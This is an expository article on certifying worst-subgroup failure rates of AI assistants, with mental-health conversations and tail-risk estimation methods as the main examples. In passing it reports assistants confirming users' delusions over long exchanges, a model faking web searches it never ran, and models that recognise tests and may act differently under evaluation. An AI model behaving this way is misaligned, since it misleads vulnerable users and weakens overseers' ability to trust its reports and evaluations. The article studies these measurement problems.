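Researchers disagree about how many people use AI assistants for mental health support. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users and arrives at 27%. It attributes the uncertainty to mixed data sources and the lack of a standard classification. A company that audits a list of groups has to choose a definition before it can measure the loss on this group. If it instead certifies a bound on the loss for every subgroup that makes up at least 3% of its users, the bound covers this group under every definition behind those estimates, as long as the company's users resemble the people in the estimates.

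The same certificate covers overlaps that an auditor might never think of, such as older speakers of a minority dialect who ask for support late at night, if they make up at least 3% of users. It is also easy to explain to a patient or a regulator: "no group of at least 3% of our users sees failures in more than 11% of its conversations". Li and colleagues list this clarity as one of the measure's main advantages. They complain that most earlier work on robust training uses sets of distributions chosen for mathematical convenience, which makes the results hard to interpret.

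### The argument from the worst-off

Rawls gave two reasons for judging an arrangement by its worst-off group, fairness and stability. Hashimoto and colleagues take up the second, that people at the bottom will consent to an arrangement and try to maintain it if it treats them as well as any arrangement could. In their model of user retention, consent means that users stay.

Hashimoto and colleagues admit that their argument inherits the standard objections to Rawls, and cite three. Mueller, Tollison and Willett objected in 1974 to his extreme aversion to risk. A strict worst-group rule would reject the assistant that fails a tenth of its users in 11% of conversations and the rest in 1%, in favor of one that fails everybody in 10%, even though nine users in ten would then see ten times as many failures. Requiring subgroups to have a minimum mass softens this. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst-subgroup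 loss is 3% for the first assistant and 10% for the second, so the preference reverses. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore also means choosing how much priority to give the worst-off.

Harsanyi proposed an alternative in 1975: add up everyone's welfare, but assume that each further gain is worth less to people who already have a lot. A simple version for the assistant is to let the harm to a user grow with the square of that user's failure rate, then average the harm over all users:

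| Failure rates | Average squared rate | Worst tenth of users |
|---|---|---|
| 11% for a tenth, 1% for the rest | 0.0013 | 11% |
| 10% for everyone | 0.0100 | 10% |
| 2.5% for everyone | 0.0006 | 2.5% |

This rule prefers the even assistant at 2.5% to the uneven one, and the uneven one to the assistant that fails everybody in 10% of conversations. Most people would probably rank them the same way. The rule also protects groups, because a group of mass $a$ has an average failure rate of at most $\sqrt{m/a}$, where $m$ is the average squared rate over all users. With $m = 0.0013$, a tenth of users can have an average rate of at most $\sqrt{0.0013/0.1}$, or 11.4%. Harsanyi's approach therefore gives up very little protection here and doesn't need a minimum mass. But somebody has to choose the curve, and a patient couldn't interpret an average squared rate of 0.0013.

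Altham objected in 1973 that Rawls attends to an abstract worst-off group and neglects actual individuals and social groups. The worst tenth of users is also an abstract group, since its members can change with every update. If an update fixes the assistant for one tenth of users and breaks it for another tenth, the certificate stays at 11%, while the second tenth sees eleven times as many failures as before.

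Hashimoto and colleagues leave the philosophical debate open, but say that fairness is a causal question and that a method using only losses can control limited aspects of it. They also warn that the worst cases may not be the people society has treated unfairly, which applies to certificates too. The bound still covers a recognised group above the minimum mass, but it limits only how high that group's loss can be. A figure of 11% may describe an ethnic minority or scattered users with long questions, and the rest of the users may be at 1%. A company that wants to know whether it is discriminating against somebody still needs group labels.

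### Groups below the minimum mass

When losses are never negative, a group of mass $a$ below $\alpha$ has an average loss of at most $\frac{\alpha}{a}W_\alpha$, so its mass times its average loss can't exceed $\alpha W_\alpha$. With a failure rate of 11% in the worst tenth of users, this limit is 0.011, so the assistant could fail every time for any group of up to 1.1% of users.

For example, let one user in 1,000 see nothing but failures. If the other 99 in the worst 100 have a failure rate of 10.1%, the worst tenth still averages 11%:

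$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.099 \times 0.101 = 0.011.$$

The remaining 900 users can stay at 1%, so the overall average is still 2%. Readers can't tell from either figure that the assistant is useless, or worse, for one person in a thousand.

The overall average already implies a bound of the same kind, with a budget of $1 \times 0.02$. For groups well below the minimum mass, the certificate's bound is therefore tighter than the one from the average by a factor of less than two.

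Some of the people whom developers worry about most belong to groups this small. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of three kinds of distress. OpenAI appears not to have published newer shares, but OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) gives a newer total of more than one billion weekly users. If the shares haven't changed, they translate into these numbers:

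| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | α/a at α = 10% | Worst-tenth failure rate that would keep the group below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 | 143 | 0.035% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million | 67 | 0.075% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million | 67 | 0.075% |

A certificate of 11% for the worst tenth gives no useful bound for any of these groups, because multiplying it by any group's multiplier gives a figure far above 100%. To keep failures below 5% among people with signs of psychosis or mania, the company would have to show that its worst tenth of users see a failure in at most about one in 2,900 conversations. Merging the groups doesn't help either. Because they overlap, they make up at most 0.37% of users together, well under the 1.1% needed for a bound below 100%.

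OpenAI warns that these shares may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect because the events are so rare. The shares also depend on whether one counts users or messages. Only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the multiplier for a certificate that counts messages is 1,000 instead of 143.

The budget can be informative when the failure itself is very rare. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076%, the assistant showed severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. Even if all of those failures had happened to severely vulnerable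 users, the rate among them would have been at most

$$300 \times 0.00076 = 23\%.$$

This follows from the average alone. A case-level certificate can't improve on it, because when losses are pass-or-fail, $\alpha W_\alpha$ equals the overall failure rate for every $\alpha$ above that rate. The 23% also depends on the model's severity ratings. These were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart.

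A smaller $\alpha$ would extend the guarantee to rarer groups, but certifying single cases at $\alpha = 0.07\%$ would take about 3.4 million independent cases, using the same margin as earlier, 5% of the maximum loss. With pass-or-fail losses, the bound would also be 100% unless the assistant failed in fewer than 0.07% of all conversations.

### Testing a named group directly

Once somebody has identified a small group, testing it directly takes far fewer conversations than sampling users at random. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in conversations with 157 simulated users in mental health crises. It included over 50,000 conversations, or roughly 650 per variant. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a company would have to sample about 930,000 users at random to find 650 who do.

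Some older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. Even the largest of these improvements would barely change a certificate. If the failure rate for 0.07% of users fell from 82% to 2%, the overall failure rate would drop by 0.056 percentage points and the rate for the worst tenth by at most 0.56 points. Both drops are smaller than the 1.6-point margin that the earlier certificate, based on 50,000 users, needed for sampling error alone.

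Targeted tests don't measure how often a real member of the group sees a failure. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, and OpenAI selects test conversations that are likely to go wrong. Results also depend heavily on the test's format. When Anthropic tested single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 did so 97.2% of the time, which made the two look almost equally safe. In tests with longer conversations, the figures were 86% for Opus 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1.

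Monitoring a named group in real traffic requires a way to recognise its members. Epocrates, a medical information service, describes a classifier for mental health conversations that detected 87% of them and correctly passed over 95% of the others. In the test data, 67% of the conversations it flagged were genuine, which implies that about a tenth of all the test conversations were about mental health. A classifier with the same error rates would do far worse on a group of 0.07%:

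$$\frac{0.87 \times 0.0007}{0.87 \times 0.0007 + 0.05 \times 0.9993} = 1.2\%.$$

Nearly 99 in 100 flagged conversations would be false alarms. Unless people reviewed the flagged conversations by hand, the failure rate among them would be a very poor estimate of the group's failure rate. OpenAI describes the same difficulty and accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases.

Safeguards for a named group can also fail in ways that only outsiders notice. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* that the non-profit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen test accounts on ChatGPT for Teens and found that the service often alerted parents late or not at all when a teenager's account discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the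 controls were active, but Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough. The sample is too small to establish how often alerts fail, but tests like this can reveal a fault that an average would not show.

The most serious drawback of this testing is that it protects only groups that someone has thought to name. A company needs the testing for people in crisis, but it also needs the certificate for large groups that aren't on its list.

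### Contexts that the data lack

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, so a sample of conversations from July contains none from that mode. A certificate based on that sample doesn't cover the mode, whatever minimum mass or radius it uses.

The damage to the overall guarantee is limited while the new context is rare. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the traffic is new, that the rest still follows some subgroup distribution of mass at least $\alpha$, and that losses cannot exceed $M$. The average loss is then at most

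$$(1-\varepsilon)\,W_\alpha + \varepsilon M.$$

If $W_\alpha = 11\%$ and 1% of the traffic comes from a new context, the bound rises to 11.9%. But for the people in that context, the only bound is $M$.

A new model creates a less obvious gap, because what a user writes in a long conversation depends on the assistant's earlier replies. The old model's records therefore aren't a sample of the conversations people will have with its successor. Anthropic still uses some old records, taking real conversations in which users had expressed distress and asking a new model to continue them midway. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these tests. Anthropic explains that the tests measure whether a model can recover from an older model's mistakes, not how well it would have handled the same person from the start.

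The company can fill the gap by releasing a new feature or model to a few users first and grading their conversations, but no guarantee covers those users. Using simulated users avoids that risk, but their conversations are less realistic.

### Groups that the data under-count

A group may be common among the people a system affects but rare in its data, as in the cancer trials with fewer than 5% non-white participants. Public collections of conversations have the same problem. The classifier that Epocrates describes was tested on WildChat, which contains only conversations that users chose to make public, and people may be less willing to share a conversation about a crisis than one about a spreadsheet.

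The issuer can allow for under-counting without knowing which groups it affects. Let $D$ be the distribution of cases in use, and suppose that no kind of case is more than $c$ times as common in $D$ as in the reference distribution $P$. If $Q$ is a subgroup of mass $\alpha$ in $D$, then

$$\alpha Q \le D \le cP,$$

so $Q$ has mass at least $\alpha/c$ in the reference distribution. A certificate at minimum mass $\alpha/c$ therefore covers every group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of actual use. If $c$ is 4, a company that wants to protect groups of 20% has to certify at 5%. In the running example this raises the bound from 6% to 11%.

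This repair needs an upper limit on $c$, which the data can't supply. For people who never share a conversation, no finite $c$ is large enough. If the issuer knows which group is under-counted and can recognise its members, it can sample more of them and weight each group by its real share. That gives a tighter bound, but it requires the group labels that the guarantee was meant to do without. It also corrects only for the group's size, not for differences between the members who enter the sample and those who stay out.

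### People who choose their inputs

Suppose one message in a million produces a dangerous answer, and the loss is 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 for anything else. The worst tenth of messages then has an average loss of only 0.001%. But an attacker who sends a million random messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, and an attacker who learns from each attempt will need fewer messages. Once a message works, other people can copy it, so its share of the traffic before the attack doesn't predict its share afterwards.

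To cover such people, the company would need a bound on the loss for every input, or at least every input in a clearly defined set. With pass-or-fail losses, this means proving that no input in the set produces a failure. The company can make this easier by blocking whole categories of request, but it will then turn away some people with legitimate questions. Testers who try to break the model can find failures, but finding none does not establish a bound.

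Attackers can also distort the certificate in the other direction. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that an adversary can create a group of high-loss cases that looks like a neglected minority. Suppose the company measures loss by whether users get what they ask for, and 1% of users make only harmful requests, which the assistant always refuses. The failure rate for the worst tenth of users rises from 11% to about 20%. Training to lower that figure would push the assistant towards granting the harmful requests. The company should score a justified refusal as a success or, as Sharma and colleagues do, screen out conversations with malicious intent. Either way, every mistake in judging intent affects the bound.

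Some users steer towards bad answers without meaning any harm. In conversations where the assistant risked distorting someone's view of reality, Sharma and colleagues found that the most common pattern was for users to seek out the distortion and build on it. In one cluster, people who believed they were under surveillance repeatedly asked for confirmation over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, and the assistant kept agreeing. These people are an ordinary part of the traffic, so a certificate based on whole conversations or users accounts for them. If the certificate is based on single messages, each question counts as a separate draw, and the certificate doesn't capture the persistence that makes the conversation dangerous.

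A high success rate per message can therefore be misleading. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI reports that its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. If failures were independent, a conversation with 50 responses would still contain at least one with a probability of

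$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 39\%.$$

Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower, but measuring how much lower requires a loss defined for whole conversations.

### Failures of different severity

A pass-or-fail loss treats a useless recipe and an answer that encourages suicide as equally bad. Suppose one assistant gives useless answers in 2% of conversations and dangerous ones in another 0.05%, while a second gives useless answers in 3% and no dangerous ones. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the case-level bound is 20.5% for the first and 30% for the second, so the first looks better.

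If a dangerous answer has a loss of 100 instead of 1, the worst tenth of conversations has an average loss of

$$\frac{0.02 \times 1 + 0.0005 \times 100}{0.1} = 0.7$$

for the first assistant and 0.3 for the second, and the order is reversed. The weight of 100 is a value judgement, and a reader may well disagree with it. The issuer can make the disagreement easier to resolve by publishing the weight at which the two assistants tie. Here that weight is 20, so anyone who considers a dangerous answer more than twenty times as bad as a useless one should prefer the rival.

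Severity weights also make the bound harder to estimate, because a few rare cases then determine most of it. If the company roughly knows these failure rates, it needs about 29,000 conversations with pass-or-fail losses to get the fixed-threshold margin from earlier down to a tenth of the bound at 95% confidence. With a weight of 100 on dangerous answers, it needs about 610,000.

Weights can't correct a loss that doesn't measure the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A company that counted a thumbs-down as the loss would assign many of these conversations the lowest loss, and could lower its certified loss by producing more of them.

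Some harm never appears in the record. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and signs in 0.018% that users had acted against their own values. They think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. The company could follow up with users or have clinicians grade a sample of conversations, but both are expensive, and following up also intrudes on users' privacy.

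### When the task itself is hard

Some users have a high loss because nobody could serve them much better. In OpenAI's reviews of mental health conversations, two clinicians reached the same verdict on a response only 71% to 77% of the time. If every response has the same probability $q$ of a dissenting verdict, two independent clinicians agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so $q$ is between 13% and 18%. Even a model that always gave the answer most clinicians prefer would then appear to fail in about one case in seven.

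A fairer measure of the model may be its *excess loss*, the difference between the conditional loss $\mu(Z)$ and the lowest conditional loss that any model could achieve, written $\mu_0(Z)$ here. Suppose that the company has these three kinds of user:

| Users | Failure rate | Lowest achievable rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth who ask about unsettled law | 11% | 10% | 1 point |
| A tenth who write in a dialect | 6% | 1% | 5 points |
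| Everyone else | 1% | 1% | 0 |

The worst tenth by failure rate are the people with legal questions, for whom an engineer could gain at most one point. The worst tenth by excess loss are the dialect speakers, for whom better training could prevent five failures in every hundred conversations. Since CVaR is coherent, the two measures are linked:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu_0) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu - \mu_0).$$

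A company can therefore report separately how much of a high bound might be due to hard tasks and how much to the model.

Nobody observes $\mu_0$, so the usual substitute is the best result so far by another model or a human expert. This hides any weakness that the model being evaluated shares with all of them. If every model on the market fails dialect speakers in 6% of conversations, these speakers' excess loss appears to be zero and their requests appear hard. Excess loss helps an engineer decide what to improve, but someone deciding whether to trust the answer to a legal question needs to know about the 11%.

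### Changes in what people ask for

The guarantee is the right tool for handling large groups that nobody has listed and changes in the proportions of things people already do with a system. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed illustrate the second. About 40% of them were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for distortion. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, the highest of any topic.

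If $Z$ is the topic, no conditional loss exceeds about 8%, so the worst-subgroup loss doesn't either, whatever the minimum mass. If people stopped asking about software and asked only about relationships, the overall rate would rise to about 8%, as long as the rate within each topic stayed the same. The company doesn't have to predict which topics will grow. The bound doesn't protect a vulnerable minority within a topic, whose own rate may be far higher.

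Such a bound can also help explain why a rate changed. Sharma and colleagues found that the rate of moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted as feedback. They could not determine why, but suggest that different people may have been giving feedback or that users may have come to trust AI more. A company that calculated the bound over topics from an early sample of feedback could compare later rates with it. If the overall rate exceeded the bound by more than sampling error, a change in the mix of existing topics could not fully explain the rise, and the company would have to look for a change in the model or in how people use it within a topic.

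## How tail risk is measured and reduced in language models

Researchers who evaluate language models use "tail risk" for three quantities. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that query $x$ gets a harmful answer. The *query risk* is $p(x)$ for a single query. The *exceedance rate* is the share of queries for which $p(x)$, or some other measure of severity, is above a chosen level. *CVaR* is the average of $p(x)$ over the worst share $\alpha$ of queries or users. Of the three, only CVaR bounds the average harm in every group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of those queries or users.

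Suppose a company compares three models on the same traffic and worries especially about one query, $q$:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with any risk | 0.1%, at 90% each | 10%, at 20% each | 1%, at 60% each |
| Risk of query $q$ | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of queries with a risk above 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 1% |
| CVaR over queries (α = 10%) | 0.9% | 20% | 6% |

Query $q$ is one of the risky queries for models A and B but not for model C, so model C has the lowest risk on $q$. Model B has the lowest exceedance rate, and model A has the lowest CVaR. The company could truthfully advertise any of the three as having the lowest tail risk, depending on which measure it used.

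Model B's 20% is also a valid bound for every group that makes up a tenth of users, if the queries are a fair sample of what users send and each user counts equally. But like a CVaR over single conversations, it doesn't show whether the harm falls on a few users or on all of them.

### The risk of a single query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 313 harmful questions without trying to bypass the models' refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

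Measuring such small risks by brute force is expensive. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers has only a 5% chance of containing one. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered version of the model that is harmful more often and then corrects for the alteration:

$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tilde\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y \mid x)}\,h(y)\right].$$

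Here $\pi$ gives the original model's probability for an answer $y$, $\tilde\pi$ gives the altered model's, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The fraction is a likelihood ratio, like the one that defines subgroups, but it corrects for a shift that the evaluator introduced on purpose. For example, if each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model and their total probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.2, 500 answers sampled from the altered model will contain about 100 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/2,000, so the estimate is $100/2{,}000/500 = 0.0001$.

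Angell and colleagues found that this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Its estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be much too low if the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely gives. The method also requires access to the model's weights and another model to judge which answers are harmful.

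Rewording a question can greatly change its risk. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to make the questions more effective. For one question about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimated risk for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst paraphrase. Testing one wording therefore tells an evaluator little about the risk for a group of users who ask the same thing in their own words.

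In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the query risk. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token (a word or part of one). The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Their algorithm searches the branches that seem most likely to lead to harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. If it misses some, the bound is weaker but still valid, because including them could only raise the total.

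In one experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was about 4 in 10 million. The 95% confidence interval from ordinary sampling went up to 5.2%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. A safety guarantee requires an upper limit, which this search does not lower. If none of $n$ sampled answers is harmful, the interval's upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, and getting it below one in 10,000 takes about 37,000 harmless answers to the same question. The experiment counted an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so the lower bound covers only the probability of those words appearing.

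Both methods hold the query fixed and vary only the answer. An evaluator cannot draw any conclusion about users from them without also knowing how often users send each query.

### How often severe behaviour occurs

An exceedance rate must be defined over a distribution of queries. The method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) draws inputs at random and always takes the model's most likely next token, so the inputs are the only source of randomness. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to the severity of whole answers. Their method, RARETRAP, only requires sending prompts and reading the answers, so it also works on commercial models.

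RARETRAP usually starts with 1,000 random prompts and finds the severity that the worst tenth of the answers exceed. It then makes small random changes to the prompts behind that tenth, keeping only changes whose answers stay above this level, until it again has 1,000 prompts. The worst tenth of these make up about 1% of the original distribution. Repeating the procedure reaches rarer and rarer behaviour. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, with length as the measure of severity, it gave these estimates:

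| Length of answer | Share of prompts with an answer at least this long |
|---|---|
| 492 tokens | 10% |
| 1,022 tokens | 1% |
| 2,243 tokens | 0.1% |
| 6,000 tokens | 0.023% |

This took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of independent random prompts would have produced fewer than one answer of 6,000 tokens on average.

Exceedance rates at many levels can be converted into a CVaR. The average excess over a threshold $\eta$ is the area under the curve of exceedance rates beyond it, so with $\eta$ at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile,

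$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_\eta^\infty P(\ell > t)\,dt.$$

The four points in the table show that the mean length of the longest tenth of answers is between about 570 and 1,180 tokens, if we ignore sampling error and treat 6,000 tokens as the maximum. More points would narrow this range.

Such a CVaR covers every large enough subgroup of RARETRAP's prompts, but these are 40-token strings that no user wrote. The method generates them by converting random numbers into positions among the tokens of a "surrogate" model. For Nemotron Nano 9B, changing the surrogate changed the estimated rate of answers with at least 20,000 tokens from 54.5% to 0.93%. Across ten open-weight models tested with the same surrogate, the rate ranged from 0.13% to 100%. Eshra and colleagues say that these figures are for controlled comparisons and do not estimate how often the behaviour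 occurs in use. They studied only excessive length and repetition, which waste computing power but are mostly not dangerous to users.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how severe the worst query will be when a model receives far more queries than an evaluator can test. They generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested versions of Claude on them. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful text, which they could compute without sampling answers.

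Jones and colleagues base their forecast on a regularity from the statistics of extreme values. If the highest query risk among $n$ queries is $10^{-s}$, the exponent $s$ tends to shrink by a constant factor whenever $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the highest risk is $10^{-6}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast would be about $10^{-2.67}$ among 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, among 100,000. In practice, they estimate the rate of change from the ten highest risks in the test set.

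Forecasts of the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, made from 100 to 1,000 test queries, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. Forecasts of the share of queries above a severity level that no test query had reached were typically off by a factor of six or seven. These forecasts are useful warnings for a developer, but an issuer who wants 95% confidence can't publish a limit that is too low a third of the time.

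Jones and colleagues also forecast the *aggregate risk*, which is the probability of at least one harmful answer among all $n$ queries:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - p(x_i)\big).$$

The probability of at least one incident approaches 1 as traffic grows, even if no user's own risk changes. A developer can use it to estimate when to expect the first incident, but not whether some group will bear most of them. All the forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and this assumption fails when attackers adapt.

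Angell and colleagues tested a similar forecast using their own estimates of query risk. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to an evaluation set and used them to predict the worst risks among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but because each question had 25 paraphrases, the random split put some wordings of nearly every question in both sets. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of the same questions, but doesn't establish whether it can predict the risk of questions on new subjects.

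### Replaying real traffic

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use real ChatGPT traffic instead of an artificial distribution. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they apply the same checks to real replies to see how accurate the forecasts were. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

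OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses simulated deployment to forecast how often a new model will show particular behaviours. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were closer for eight of the eleven behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

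The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools available to the model, and expect better engineering to reduce them.

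Because the messages come from real users, even an average rate limits how high the rate can be in a large enough subgroup. At an average of 35.2 per 100,000, no group that sends at least 1% of the messages can see calculator hacking in more than 3.5% of the replies it receives. Based on the forecast, this limit would have been 0.17%, so a company that published it before the release would have understated the limit by a factor of about twenty.

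The simulation also loses resolution for rare events. OpenAI says that it can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By OpenAI's earlier estimate, 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A failure just below the limit of resolution could therefore affect up to 5% of the replies to those messages:

$$\frac{1/200{,}000}{0.0001} = 0.05.$$

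A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. For such failures, OpenAI still recommends adversarial tests and other targeted analysis.

Another advantage of replaying traffic over using artificial prompts is that the model is less likely to recognise the test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but nearly 100% of traditional evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so a CVaR calculated from its answers may be too low.

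Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead, as Williams and colleagues did with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic, and 63.9% of the time the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better. A bound calculated this way would cover only subgroups of the volunteers who shared their conversations.

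### The worst twentieth of a list of prompts

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, do report a CVaR. They gave eleven models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three other language-model judges score every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Two of the judges were also among the models under evaluation. If $h_1, \dots, h_4$ are the four scores, each between 0 and 1, the loss for a prompt is

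$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log(1-h_i),$$

apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. This loss keeps rising as several scores approach 1, whereas a combined score between 0 and 1 would barely distinguish one very bad answer from another. The main result for each model is its average loss on the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 of them:

| Model | Average loss | CVaR (α = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
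| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

In the figures Abhishek and colleagues published for the eleven models, ranking by average loss gives the same order as ranking by CVaR, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Among models whose averages are within 10% of each other, the CVaRs differ by less than 14%. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that averages hide large differences in the tail, or its claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold there. On this list of prompts, CVaR adds information about how bad the worst answers are but hardly changes which model one would choose.

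Each CVaR is a valid subgroup bound for the list because no set of 46 or more of these prompts has a higher average loss in the recorded answers. But no one knows what share of real users send such prompts, because Abhishek and colleagues chose them to probe for harm. They say that SHARP does not estimate real-world rates of harm or guarantee fairness for a population. A low loss can also mean that a model refused to answer, which may fail the person who asked.

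### Fine-tuning against the worst answers

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to earn a high average reward. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original. Since many good answers can make up for a few terrible ones in an average, Chaudhary and colleagues proposed in 2024 to maximise a CVaR of the reward instead. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write this objective as

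$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the model's random answer to prompt $x$ and $G$ is the reward minus the penalty. CVaR here is the average of the *lowest* share $\alpha$ of rewards, because a low reward is bad.

The objective averages the worst answers to each prompt separately, then averages the results over all prompts. Löhr and colleagues criticised this kind of average over separate tails. The objective guards against random variation that produces bad answers, but it holds the mix of prompts fixed. A subgroup guarantee allows that mix to change, and when the subgroups are groups of users, it averages over the random variation in the answers.

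For pass-or-fail losses, the tail for a prompt with failure rate $p$ is $\min(1, p/\alpha)$. Suppose one assistant fails on a tenth of prompts 11% of the time and on the rest 1% of the time, while another fails on every prompt 2% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the fine-tuning measure is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 19\%$$

for the uneven assistant and 20% for the even one, so it slightly prefers the assistant that neglects a tenth of the prompts. Since $\min(1, p/\alpha)$ is concave in $p$, concentrating the same number of failures on fewer prompts can never make this measure worse. Real rewards are graded, and improving the worst answers may well help badly served users, but the objective does not give those users priority.

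The earlier method requires a separate training run for each $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is. In each training step, they draw prompts and values of $\alpha$, then sample several answers for each pair. A small network predicts the cutoff for the worst share of rewards, and the update gives extra weight to rewards below that cutoff. On Pythia-70M, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the single model performed about as well as models trained for a single $\alpha$. Feeding $\alpha$ into the model's parameters controlled its behaviour more reliably than writing it in the prompt.

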